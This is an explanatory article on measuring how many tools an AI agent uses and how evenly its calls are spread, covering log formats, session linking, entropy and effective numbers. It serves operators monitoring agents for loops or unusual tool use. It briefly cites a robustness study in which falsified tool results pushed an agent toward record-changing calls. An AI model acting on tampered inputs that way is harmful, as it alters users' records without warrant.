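# Measuring how many tools an AI agent uses and how its calls are spread across them

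## What tool-call records show and why breadth is measured

Measures of tool-use breadth summarise how many different tools an AI agent uses and how evenly its calls are spread across them. Whoever runs an agent can use them to notice, with little extra work, that it has got stuck or started doing something unusual, because the software often already keeps the necessary records. Ecologists have long used the same statistics to describe the variety of species in a habitat, and economists to describe how far a few firms dominate a market. The arithmetic is well established, but their use on agents is recent and rests on a handful of studies, mostly preprints from 2026, so there is still little evidence that they reveal anything useful about agents.

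### How an agent calls a tool

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it tools and runs it in a loop, passing the result of each action back to the model before the next one. In Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish agents from workflows. A programmer fixes the steps of a workflow in advance, whereas an agent's model directs the process and picks the tools as it goes. A workflow's tool-call count therefore mostly reflects the programmer's code, while an agent's reflects the model's choices.

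A tool is a named function that a model can call, along with a description of what it does and what inputs it needs. Searching a set of documents, running a command and sending an email can each be a tool. Many tools pass the request to an outside service through its API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the service accepts from other programs. An API endpoint is an address where the service accepts one kind of request. A bank might have one endpoint for reading a balance and another for making a payment.

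The application runs the tools, not the model. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application sends the model the task and the tools it could call, and the model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the inputs. The application executes the code and sends the output back to the model, which produces either an answer or another call. The loop usually ends when the task is complete, though Anthropic notes that developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. Because every call passes through the application, the application can log it.

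Much of this traffic now runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A program called a server offers the tools, and a client inside the agent's application requests the list, shows it to the model and sends the model's chosen call to the server. Under the July 2026 specification, the list may change over time and may vary with the requester's permissions (Model Context Protocol, 2026, *Tools*). When a call fails, the client should give the model the error so that it can correct the inputs and try again, which means that some repeated calls are intended.

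The same revision made counting easier. Requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, which is separate from the message body. The release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), notes that a gateway can meter calls from the header, so an operator can count calls to each tool without reading the body.

### What a short trace contains

A trace is the time-ordered record of an agent's tool calls and other steps. Here is an invented one, from a customer-support agent handling a complaint about a damaged item.

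| Time | Tool | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:04 | get_customer | email address | record found |
| 10:02:06 | get_order | order number | delivered three days ago |
| 10:02:11 | search_articles | "damaged item refund" | three articles |
| 10:02:15 | search_articles | "damaged item photo" | one article |
| 10:02:21 | issue_refund | £84 | error: above order total |
| 10:02:25 | issue_refund | £48 | accepted |
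| 10:02:28 | update_ticket | status: closed | accepted |

These seven lines show that the agent looked up the customer and the order before attempting a refund, that the first attempt failed and the next succeeded, and that 24 seconds passed between the first call and the last. A reader can't tell from them whether the customer deserved the refund, because the article retrieved at 10:02:15 may have required a photograph that the customer never sent. The trace also doesn't show whether the model took the article into account.

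Breadth measures use only the column of tool names and ignore its order, which here leaves five tools, two of them called twice. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) presents a monitoring framework that uses records of this kind and needs no access to the model's weights or internal states. The framework depends on the quality of the logging, and it can compute only a partial view if the agent's software does not expose its intermediate steps.

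What a tool-call record can show also depends on who holds it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. The researchers could not reliably group these requests into sessions, the continuous runs of one agent, so they analysed each call in isolation and could not reconstruct longer sequences of behaviour. With Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, they could follow the work from start to finish. A business that runs its own support agent can normally do the same, but its model supplier may well be limited to analysing separate calls.

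### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People who say that an agent "uses a lot of tools" may mean that it has many tools available, that it called many of them at least once, that it spread its calls evenly, or that it made many calls. The first row of the table describes a support agent that has eight tools available and divides 200 calls equally among five of them. Each later row changes one of these four quantities and keeps the other three fixed.

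| Change | Tools available | Tools used at least once | Calls to each tool used | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 200 |
| More tools available | 16 | 5 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 200 |
| Fewer tools used | 8 | 4 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 200 |
| Less even use | 8 | 5 | 100, 50, 30, 15, 5 | 200 |
| More calls | 8 | 5 | 400, 400, 400, 400, 400 | 2,000 |

The support-agent example, also invented, is the day of less even use. The agent makes 100 article searches, 50 order look-ups, 30 customer look-ups, 15 ticket updates and 5 refunds. Article search accounts for half of all calls, whereas no tool accounts for more than a fifth on the even day.

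The number of tools available is part of the agent's set-up, and an operator can double it without changing how the agent behaves. It is also the number most likely to be missing from the log. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the list of tool definitions an opt-in field. An analyst may therefore see that an agent used five tools without knowing whether it had five or fifty available.

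The market for tools as a whole shows a similar pattern. In *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 177,436 tools published through MCP between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development and IT tools made up 67% of those published but 90% of downloads. Even a download does not show that an agent called the tool.

The number of tools used at least once reflects an agent's behaviour only crudely, which is why evenness is measured as well. A day on which one tool receives 196 calls and four others receive one each counts as five tools, the same as the perfectly even day. A single stray call to a sixth tool raises the count but hardly changes the share of calls that goes to each tool.

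Shares need to be reported with total call volume because they don't reflect it. An agent that makes ten times its usual number of calls in its usual proportions has the same shares as before. Volume can also distort shares when many runs are pooled. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) classified the steps in 75 failed runs of one agent on a set of hard questions. Tool use made up 61.0% of the pooled steps, but all of those tool steps came from a single long run. The average of the per-run shares was 1.3%. Anthropic acknowledges a related bias in its sample of individual calls, in which deployments that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents repeatedly editing files, count for more than those that finish in a few.

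### Why anyone watches breadth

One reason to measure breadth is to notice when an agent gets stuck or narrows the range of tools it uses. It may keep running the same search or retrying a failing call after retries have stopped helping. This is a fairly common complaint. In a sample of 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic attributes 17% to the agent being slow, hanging or excessive, though Claude classified the interruptions and the category includes more than loops.

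Repetition is common among failures too. Zhou and colleagues had a model label the errors in failed runs on the same question set. It found repetitive cycles in 36.8% of failures by one agent program, OpenCode, and 39.4% of failures by another, ZeroClaw. But it labeled 13.0% of the OpenCode failures, and none of the ZeroClaw failures, as exhausting the budget. Repetition and exhausting the budget are evidently different problems, which is another reason to record volume separately.

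The other purpose is to notice when an agent calls tools it does not normally use. Arigbabu gives the example of a family of tasks that has historically needed one retrieval tool, where an alert would trigger if the agent suddenly used a wider mix. Such a shift can happen without an attacker or a change of instructions. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) replayed retail customer-service tasks and falsified one field in one tool result. Some of the false results made the model more likely to call tools that change records and less likely to read the records again.

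The stakes of an unfamiliar call have probably also risen. AISI found that tools that act on outside systems, rather than read or analyse, grew from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads over 16 months.

Narrow use is not a fault in itself. If an agent only answers questions from a manual, its record should normally show calls only to the search tool. Some developers also keep the set of tools small on purpose. *GenericAgent* (2026), a technical report on an agent of that name, argues that each extra tool takes up room in the text the model must read and makes the choice of tool more ambiguous, which leads to errors and needless retries.

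Experimental evidence that fewer tools are better is mixed. Zhou and colleagues removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from agents built on two models and tested the agents on two sets of questions. Average accuracy rose in three of four comparisons for OpenCode and fell in three of four for ZeroClaw. In one OpenCode comparison, correct attempts at competition mathematics problems rose from 104 to 116 out of 120, although the number of problems solved at least once fell from 30 to 29. The instructions changed along with the tools, so the smaller tool set may not explain all of the gain.

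Arigbabu therefore treats a low value as something that may only reflect appropriate specialisation, and any change as a reason to open the trace. The support for this reading is slight. It comes from 72 synthetic runs, in which he knew the behaviour patterns beforehand, and six real ones. In the synthetic runs, an agent that only searched and an agent with no tools both scored zero on his measure of tool variety, although their success rates were 72% and 39%. The number of calls would have distinguished them.

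### Two meanings of entropy

Entropy is the usual measure of how evenly calls are spread, but the term can be confusing because papers on tool use also apply it to something else. Entropy is computed from a set of probabilities or shares, and what it measures depends on which outcomes they describe. It is zero when everything falls on one outcome, and it grows as the outcomes become more numerous and more equal.

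For breadth, the outcomes are the tools, and the shares come from calls the agent has already made over some period. Token entropy instead describes the model's uncertainty at a single moment about the next token, the word or word fragment it is about to write, so the outcomes are the entire vocabulary. A log of tool names is enough to calculate breadth. Token entropy requires the model's own probabilities, which Zhou and colleagues recorded only where the system supplied them, and then only for the most likely tokens.

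Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, measure token entropy. They average it over the reasoning a model writes before a tool call and again over the reasoning that follows, and take the difference. In one of their models, entropy fell by about 0.025 on average after calls that a second model judged good, and rose by about 0.019 after calls it judged poor. This finding concerns the quality of single calls, not breadth, and the agents had mainly two tools, a Python interpreter and a search engine, so there was little breadth to measure. Zhou and colleagues often saw entropy drop after tool results in runs that ended in a wrong answer, so a drop is not a dependable sign of success.

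*EGSS* (Mao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses "tool entropy" to mean the model's uncertainty at one step about which tool to call next, while Arigbabu uses the same term for the spread of calls already made. Xu and colleagues measured the per-step uncertainty in their retail agent, which at each point could call one of 16 tools or reply to the customer. Before any tampering, the median was about 0.005 nats (units of entropy based on the natural logarithm), against a possible maximum of 2.83, so the model was usually almost certain what to do next at the step they examined.

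An agent can be nearly certain which tool to call next at every step and still use its tools broadly. If it strictly alternates between reading a file and editing it, its uncertainty about the next tool stays close to zero, yet each tool gets half of the calls, so the entropy of the tool shares is the maximum possible for two tools. Conversely, an agent that only searches but is unsure how to phrase each query has high token entropy and a tool-share entropy of exactly zero.

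## Choosing what to count as a tool, an agent and a session

Every breadth measure starts from a count of calls to each tool. The analyst must first decide when two calls go to the same tool, which agents' calls to combine, where one run ends and the next begins, and whether to count failed and repeated calls. Depending on these decisions, the same 100 calls can count as using one tool or six, so the decisions can affect the result more than the choice of formula.

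### What makes two calls the same tool

The simplest way to count tools is by name. The main weakness of this method is that it counts the shell, a program that runs typed commands, as one tool, because developers usually give it to an agent that way. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 shell calls: 40 to git, which keeps versions of code, 30 to pytest, which runs tests, 20 to grep, which searches text, and 10 to curl, which transfers data over the web. The agent used one tool if we count by name, but four if we count by command. If the git calls consist of 25 checks for changed files, 10 saved versions and 5 uploads to a shared server, counting each git operation separately raises the total to six.

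| Unit | Number of units | Calls to each | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 1 | 100 | 100% |
| Command | 4 | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 40% |
| Command and subcommand | 6 | 30, 25, 20, 10, 10, 5 | 30% |
| Broad class | 4 | read 45, execute 30, communicate 15, write 10 | 45% |

Real coding agents do rely on the shell this heavily. Running commands accounts for 73.4% of tool calls in SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of traces from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Bob (2026), an AI agent, reported on 24 hours of its own logs in the self-published *What 3,122 Tool Calls Reveal About How an AI Agent Works*. The shell made up 86% of its calls, and 35 of the 117 sessions used nothing else. Those 35 sessions were mostly health checks, but counting tools by name would give them the lowest possible breadth whatever commands they ran.

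Counting each shell command as a separate tool requires a rule for calls that combine commands. An agent often enters a folder and runs the tests there in one line, and a rule that uses the first word would count that call as "change folder". Scripts are harder to classify because a single call can run a script that contacts ten services, and even the full text of the command may not show which ones.

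The opposite error occurs when developers split one service into many tools. Suppose a calendar service has ten endpoints, for listing events, creating them, moving them and so on, and an agent calls each one ten times. Counting by endpoint gives ten tools, each with 10% of the calls, while counting by service gives one. Counted by tool name, this agent looks ten times as broad as the coding agent, though it only managed a calendar.

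Counting by endpoint alone can merge different actions, because one web address can accept several methods, the verbs that tell a service what to do. For example, a GET request to an order's address reads the order, while a DELETE request to the same address removes it. Counting raw addresses can inflate the total, because they often contain record numbers. Unless the analyst removes those numbers, an agent that reads 50 orders seems to have used 50 endpoints.

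Counting tools by name can also split one tool into two. Bob runs inside two programs, one that calls the shell "Bash" and one that calls it "shell". The 86% figure combines them, but the post lists three "Bash" calls in a row and three "shell" calls in a row as separate common sequences.

Broad classes such as read, write, execute and communicate avoid most naming problems and make different agents easier to compare. TraceLab sorts tool names into six classes and publishes the mapping so that others can check it. But classes hide differences between the calls in them, and a tool's name may not be enough to determine its class. In the table, all ten curl calls count as communication, although curl can download a public page or upload a private file.

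A classifier can use a call's inputs and the preceding steps as well as the tool's name. In the preprint *Your Agent Has a Genome*, Deng (2026), an independent researcher, classified each step in 347 runs of one agent, which had more than 20 tools, as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. Reading a file counted as exploring if the agent had not seen it before and as verifying if the agent had recently written to it, a real difference that the tool's name doesn't show.

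The scheme also counts an immediate retry of the same tool after an error as verifying, so a string of failing retries would look like careful checking. Planning steps aren't tool calls, and the model labels them itself. When Deng applied the scheme to SWE-agent, a coding agent that must issue a command on every turn, planning came out at 0% by design. Comparing the two agents by class would therefore make SWE-agent look narrower for reasons unrelated to its choices.

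The best unit for counting tools depends on what the operator wants to notice. Someone worried about unauthorised payments needs to separate calls by at least endpoint and method, while someone looking for a stuck coding agent probably needs to separate them by the command run inside the shell. Reporting a fine count beside a coarse one takes little extra work, and a large gap between them is a sign that the result depends heavily on the unit. Some measures treat similar tools as partly the same, so the choice of unit affects the result less, but it still has an effect.

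### Whose calls belong together

Many agents now hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which are further runs of a model with their own instructions and often their own tools. In the example below, a lead agent delegates to four sub-agents.

| Agent | Delegate | Search | Read | Edit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sub-agent A | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sub-agent B | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
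| Sub-agent C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Sub-agent D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| All together | 4 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Each agent uses only one tool, but together they use five, and no tool accounts for more than 24% of the calls. The pooled row would be the same if every sub-agent had used each of the four working tools six times, so you can't tell from it whether the sub-agents are specialists or generalists. It also wouldn't change if A and B swapped jobs.

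Pooling the lead agent's calls with those of its sub-agents makes sense if the aim is to describe how the system carries out a task. The analyst then also has to decide whether to count delegation calls, since the work they hand off already appears elsewhere in the log. Finding an agent that has got stuck requires keeping each agent's calls separate.

Pooling a fleet's calls can hide one agent's problem almost completely. Suppose 100 agents each make 96 calls, spread evenly over four tools, including search. If one agent then gets stuck and makes 240 extra searches, searches rise from 25% to about 79% of its own calls, but only to about 27% of the fleet's.

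An outside service often can identify only the credential used for a call, such as an API key, and not the individual agent. If an agent that only searches shares a credential with an unrelated agent that only sends email, the two will look like one agent that does both. An agent that holds a separate credential for each service will look like several narrow agents to anyone who groups calls by credential.

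### Linking calls into sessions

Deciding where a session starts and stops has a similar effect. An agent that makes 20 searches and then 20 edits in one session uses two tools equally, but if the log splits that work at the halfway point, it shows two sessions with one tool each.

Studies divide an agent's work into different units. TraceLab defines a session as one continuous trace of work that may cover several user requests, a request as everything from one user input to the final response, and a step as one call to the model. In its Claude Code data, Anthropic timed turns, which run from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. A session can contain many turns, so measurements per turn will usually show a narrower range of tools than measurements per session.

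Often the log contains nothing that reliably links one request to another, as with requests to Anthropic's public API. The company's researchers suggest that the industry work together on linking methods that protect privacy. Until such methods exist, any model supplier that reports breadth "per session" for its customers' agents should explain how it identified the sessions.

One workaround is to group calls from the same credential and start a new session after a long enough gap. TraceLab suggests that short gaps are risky. Most of its calls finish in under a second, but the slowest 1% of calls that delegate work or manage tasks take about ten minutes or more. A five-minute rule based on start times would split a session while the agent was still waiting for such a call. A longer gap merges distinct jobs, and no gap can separate two sessions that run at the same time under one credential.

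It is better to record the agent's identifier when the call happens. OpenTelemetry, the logging standard, stores each operation as a span, which is a record with a start and an end time. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* puts the agent's identifier, name and version on the span for the agent's run, along with a conversation identifier where one is available. The standard doesn't list these fields for the span of a tool call, so an analyst has to follow the links from each tool call up to the agent's run. If the log has lost those links, the analyst can still see which tools were called but not which agent called them.

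Applications that manage their own conversation history may have to add the identifier themselves. Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, had this problem. According to its *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, Drupal's records linked calls through undocumented tag prefixes, and every dashboard had to rebuild the grouping separately. No existing dashboard could read one new prefix. The proposed fix is to adopt OpenTelemetry's conversation and agent identifiers.

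MCP also has a session identifier, but it covers the connection between a client and a server, so an agent that uses three servers can have three identifiers during a single run. The package documentation *mcp* (pkg.go.dev, 2026) describes a more useful link, in which the client sends the trace's identifying details inside the MCP request so that the client's and server's records join into one trace.

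### Which calls count

Attempted calls are the better default for studying behaviour, with successes reported separately, because counting only successes can hide a loop of failed calls that a breadth measure might otherwise reveal. Suppose an agent makes two successful calls to each of five tools, then calls one of them 40 more times and fails every time. That tool's share is 84% of attempted calls but 20% of successful calls, the same as every other tool's. The dashboard in IBM's *Monitoring tool usage* takes a similar approach, showing the number of tools used, total calls, successful calls and failed calls as separate figures.

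OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, warns that an MCP tool can fail and still return a response that is successful at the protocol level, with only a field inside the response marking the error. Counting every response that arrives as a success will therefore overstate the success rate.

A failed call also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did anything wrong. In Bob's logs, 11 of 22 calls to a command for saving code failed in one day. A follow-up over seven days found 394 failures in 1,638 calls, and Bob attributed 77% of the failures to a safety check that blocks a save when other sessions have left unfinished changes. The follow-up averaged 234 calls a day, more than ten times the total in the one-day count. Bob doesn't explain the difference, but the follow-up may have defined a call differently.

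Retries can come from the model or from an application's network code. The model generated the two refund requests in the support trace separately, so they should count as two calls. But when a request times out, the network code may resend it without involving the model, and the service may then receive three requests for one call by the model. A log inside the application will probably show one call and a gateway log will show three, so the same work can give a tool a different share of calls depending on where someone counts them.

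A model can also issue several calls in one step. If it makes five searches in one step and one edit in the next, search makes up 83% of the calls but appears in half of the steps. TraceLab counts every call separately, which is the usual choice for measuring breadth, but a count by step is closer to the number of decisions the model made.

An application may answer a repeated search with a cached result, without contacting the search service. The model still chose to search, so the call should be counted when measuring its behaviour but not when measuring load on the service. OpenTelemetry's cache fields count the input text that a model provider has stored and reused, so they don't show whether a tool's result came from a cache.

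MCP logs need filtering before tool calls are counted, because only one of the 25 message types listed in OpenTelemetry's *MCP* is a request to call a tool. Others check that the server is still running or fetch the list of tools. One retrieves a document from the server, which an analyst might reasonably count even though it isn't formally a tool call.

The same tool call can also appear twice, once in the client's records and once in the server's. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) shows both in one trace, with the server's span inside the client's. Under the standard, if other software is already recording the tool's execution, the MCP software should add its details to that span instead of creating another. This avoids one kind of duplicate, but the client and server spans still need to be separated. In the support-agent example, if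 article search runs through MCP and the other tools don't, counting both spans turns 100 searches into 200 and raises search's share of calls from 50% to 67% with no change in the agent's behavior.

Giving each call equal weight is also a choice. In TraceLab, calls longer than a minute make up 3.4% of calls but 83.6% of the time spent in tools. Some of that time is spent waiting for a user, so duration is an imperfect measure of effort. But an operator who cares about cost or delay could get very different results by weighting calls by duration.

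### What the logs record and what names leave out

OpenTelemetry's rules for generative AI are the closest thing to a common format for these records. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists these fields for a tool call.

| Field | Requirement | Use in measuring breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Operation name | Required | Separates tool calls from model calls |
| Error type | Required if the call failed | Separates failures from successes |
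| Tool name | Recommended | Gives the basic unit |
| Tool description | Recommended if available | Helps to assign a broad class |
| Tool type | Recommended if available | Separates functions the client runs from other kinds of tool |
| Call identifier | Recommended if available | Helps to find duplicates |
| Arguments | Opt-in | Reveal the command, endpoint or target |
| Result | Opt-in | Shows what came back |

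The software that automatically produces these records may not cover every tool, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add records by hand for the calls it misses. If they don't, the measured breadth will be too low, and the log won't show that any tools are missing.

The format is also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these rules to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the project no longer maintains the old page. Software written for an earlier version should keep using the old format unless someone switches it over. Two systems following OpenTelemetry can therefore produce different records, and a mid-month software update can look like a change in the agent's behaviour.

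By default, the standard leaves out the arguments and results. Without them, an analyst can't separate shell calls by command or tell 50 searches for the same phrase from 50 different searches, which makes loops much harder to detect.

Logging only tool names helps protect privacy. In the support trace, it leaves out the customer's email address and order number, which appear in the tool inputs. OpenTelemetry warns that both tool arguments and results may contain sensitive information. Turning off the argument and result fields isn't always enough, because the optional chat-history field described in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* can hold the same data.

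An application can keep some of the detail by reducing each call to a safe label before saving it. For example, it can keep "git push" and discard the rest of the line, or keep an endpoint's method and remove the record number. To detect exact repeats, it can also save a keyed fingerprint of the input, a code that is always the same for the same input but is hard to reverse without the key. OpenTelemetry recommends storing full content in production separately, with its own access controls, so that the main log holds only a reference.

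### What to write down beside a figure

A statement such as "the agent used five tools" needs the following details before anyone can compare it with another figure:

- the unit, including how the analyst divided shell commands and merged different names for the same tool;
- the actor, and whether the count includes sub-agents and the calls that delegate work to them;
- the start and end of the session or window, and the identifier or time gap that linked its calls;
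- whether the count covers attempted or successful calls, and how it treats automatic retries, parallel calls and cached results;
- where the log came from, which version of the format it used, and which tools it doesn't cover.

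## Calculating how many tools an agent effectively uses

After deciding what counts as a tool and a call, an analyst can reduce the log to the number of calls to each tool. Several standard measures summarize these counts as a single number. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to rarely called tools, and most can be converted to a common scale, the effective number of tools.

### Measures from one day of calls

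All the measures except the plain count of tools use each tool's share, which is its calls divided by the total. The table below gives the shares for the support-agent example. Its last two columns show each tool's contribution to the sums for Simpson concentration and Shannon entropy, with entropy to three decimal places.

| Tool | Calls | Share (p) | p² | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article search | 100 | 0.500 | 0.250000 | 0.347 |
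| Order look-up | 50 | 0.250 | 0.062500 | 0.347 |
| Customer look-up | 30 | 0.150 | 0.022500 | 0.285 |
| Ticket update | 15 | 0.075 | 0.005625 | 0.194 |
| Refund | 5 | 0.025 | 0.000625 | 0.092 |
| Total | 200 | 1.000 | 0.341250 | 1.264 |

The agent used 5 distinct tools, and the largest share is 0.5. Both figures are easy to explain, but each leaves out most of the information in the table. For example, the largest share stays at 0.5 however the agent divides the other half of its calls among the other tools.

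Shannon entropy uses every share:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here ln is the natural logarithm and Σ is the sum over all the tools the agent used. The example day gives 1.264 nats, or 1.824 bits if the logarithms are to base 2. The measure comes from communications engineering, where Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, studied, among other things, how the statistical structure of messages could be used to send them more efficiently.

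*Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) describes entropy in bits as the smallest average number of yes/no questions needed to identify an item. The best way to identify one of the support agent's calls is to ask whether it was an article search, then whether it was an order look-up, and so on down the table. This takes 1.85 questions on average. The entropy is slightly lower because it is a limit that a questioner can approach only by identifying many calls together.

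Simpson concentration adds up the squared shares:

λ = Σ p²

The example gives a concentration of 0.341. Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, explained this figure as the chance that two individuals picked randomly and independently belong to the same group. So if we pick two of the day's calls at random, allowing the same call to come up twice, there is a 34% chance that both went to the same tool. With five tools, the value can't fall below 0.2, and it reaches 1 when every call goes to one tool. Economists call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and often multiply it by 10,000. Some papers instead report the Gini-Simpson index, which is one minus the concentration, or 0.659 here.

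Normalised evenness is the entropy divided by the highest value possible for that number of tools, so a value of 1 means the agent uses all of them equally. The highest value for five tools is ln 5, or 1.609, so the support agent's evenness is 1.264 / 1.609 = 0.785.

The refund row shows that these measures give a rare tool very different weights. Refunds account for one of the five distinct tools, about 7% of the entropy, and only 0.2% of the Simpson concentration. An operator who mainly worries about refunds would therefore learn very little about them from the concentration, even if refund calls doubled.

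### From an index to an effective number

The effective number of tools is the number of equally used tools that would give the same index value as the observed mix. Jost's general method for finding it is to calculate the index for D equally used tools, each with a share of 1/D, then set the result equal to the observed value and solve for D.

An agent that uses D tools equally has an entropy of ln D. Setting ln D = 1.264 gives D = e^1.264 = 3.54, so the support agent's calls are as varied as if it had used about three and a half tools equally. The Simpson concentration for D equally used tools is D × (1/D)² = 1/D, so the support agent's concentration of 0.341 gives an effective number of 1/0.341 = 2.93.

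We can handle both cases at once by raising each share to a power q, called the order. For D equally used tools, the sum of p^q is D × (1/D)^q, or D^(1 − q). Setting this equal to the observed sum and solving for D gives the general formula:

D = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

| Order (q) | Calculation for the support agent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 |
| 1 | e^1.264 | 3.54 |
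| 2 | 1 / 0.341 | 2.93 |
| Infinity | 1 / 0.5 | 2 |

At order 0, every used tool contributes 1 whatever its share, so the formula simply counts tools. (The sum leaves out tools with no calls.)

Order 1 needs more care, because the exponent 1/(1 − q) would then require dividing by zero. But as q gets closer to 1, the effective number settles on a definite limit. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

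ln D = ln(Σ p^q) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, the sum Σ p^q approaches 1, so the top and bottom of the fraction for ln D both approach zero. We can then use L'Hôpital's rule from calculus to replace the top and bottom with their rates of change with respect to q. At q = 1, these are Σ p ln p and −1, so ln D approaches −Σ p ln p. This is the Shannon entropy H, so the effective number of order 1 is e^H.

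As q grows without limit, the largest share outweighs all the others in the sum, and the effective number approaches 1 divided by that share.

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) describes the same formula in terms of averages. Each call has a share, which is the share of the tool it went to, and the effective number of tools is one divided by the average of those shares over all calls. The order only decides which kind of average to use. The ordinary average is 0.341, which gives the effective number of order 2. The geometric average is 0.282, which gives 3.54, and the harmonic average is 0.2, which gives 5.

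Ecologists call these quantities Hill numbers, after a 1973 paper by M. Hill. According to Jost, the term "effective number of species" goes back to MacArthur in 1965, and economists use the term "numbers equivalent". Jost also proves that every index that depends only on Σ p^q, and always rises or always falls as that sum increases, gives the same effective number. For example, Simpson concentration, its reciprocal and the Gini-Simpson index all convert to 2.93. Analysts can therefore usually compare results from papers that use different indices.

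Hill numbers also have a theoretical justification. In *Entropy and Diversity*, Leinster (2020) proves that they are the only diversity measures based on shares alone that have a certain set of natural properties. One of the properties listed in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), a machine-learning paper that builds on this work, is that the order in which the types appear does not affect the measured diversity.

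The effective number measures how calls are spread across tools but doesn't show which tools they went to. This seems harmless for species but is awkward for tools. If the support agent made 100 refunds and 5 article searches, with everything else the same, no value in the table would change. An analyst should therefore report the effective number together with the names of the most-used tools.

### Why effective numbers are easier to read than entropy

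Ten equally used tools have an effective number of 10 at every order, and twenty have an effective number of 20. This doubling raises the entropy by only 30%, from 2.30 to 3.00 nats, and raises the Gini-Simpson index only from 0.90 to 0.95.

Jost gives an example of how raw entropy can mislead. Suppose researchers measure an entropy of 4.5 in a habitat before a treatment and 4.1 afterwards. The effective number of species has fallen from 90 to 60, a loss of a third of the diversity, but the researchers would normally describe the drop in entropy as small. An operator who monitors the raw entropy of an agent with many tools could make the same mistake.

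The doubling also works for unequal mixes. Suppose a software update splits each of the support agent's tools into two, and the agent uses both halves equally. Each term p^q in the sum becomes two terms of (p/2)^q, which multiplies the sum by 2^(1 − q). Applying the final exponent turns this factor into 2, so the effective number doubles at every order. At order 1, it goes from 3.54 to 7.08. Entropy would go from 1.264 to 1.957, which is hard to recognize as a doubling without converting it to an effective number.

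Another benefit is that the effective number doesn't depend on the unit of entropy. Xu and colleagues report entropies in nats, and Arigbabu reports them in bits. The effective number is e^H when H is in nats and 2^H when H is in bits, and both give 3.54 for the support agent.

### Adding 2,000 repeated calls

Suppose the support agent gets stuck late in the day and searches the articles 2,000 more times. The table also includes a row for the point after the first 200 of these searches.

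| Measure | Ordinary day | 200 extra searches | 2,000 extra searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total calls | 200 | 400 | 2,200 |
| Distinct tools (order 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Largest share | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Shannon entropy (nats) | 1.264 | 0.848 | 0.237 |
| Simpson concentration | 0.341 | 0.585 | 0.912 |
| Normalised evenness | 0.785 | 0.527 | 0.147 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 3.54 | 2.33 | 1.27 |
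| Effective number, order 2 | 2.93 | 1.71 | 1.10 |
| Effective number, order infinity | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.05 |

The number of distinct tools doesn't change, so you can't use it to detect this kind of loop. The effective numbers of tools of orders 1 and 2 both fall close to 1, as they should when one tool accounts for 95% of the calls.

More than half of the fall happens in the first 200 extra calls. After that, there is little room left to fall, and making the loop ten times as long (20,000 calls) would only lower the order 1 value from 1.27 to 1.04. Once a loop dominates the record, the effective number is therefore a poor guide to the loop's size, whereas the total number of calls keeps rising with every repeat. How large a fall should trigger an alert depends on how much these values vary in ordinary work.

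### Which order to use

The choice of order determines how much weight rare tools get. Leinster gives the example of the great apes, which have eight species, although 99.99% of all individuals are human. The effective number of species is eight at order 0 and very close to one at order 1 or above. A conservationist could reasonably prefer the first figure, while someone estimating the apes' effect on the planet could reasonably prefer the second.

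Order 0 suits an operator who wants to know when an agent calls a tool for the first time. If the support agent makes one stray call to a sixth tool, order 0 rises from 5 to 6, while order 1 rises from 3.54 to 3.63 and order 2 from 2.93 to 2.96, changes that are too small to notice. But because a single rare call affects order 0 so much, it is a bad summary of typical behaviour. A short log may also miss rare tools, which would make order 0 too low.

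A study of ordinary software shows how much rare cases can inflate a plain count. In *Empirical Evidence of Large-Scale Diversity in API Usage of Object-Oriented Software*, Mendez, Baudry and Monperrus (2013) used measures from ecology to study how Java programs use common components. For each component, they counted the different combinations of functions that programmers called on it. StringBuilder, a component for assembling text, had 643 combinations, but only 8 appeared at least 150 times. The study is a precedent for the method, but it examined code written by people and so is not evidence of how agents behave.

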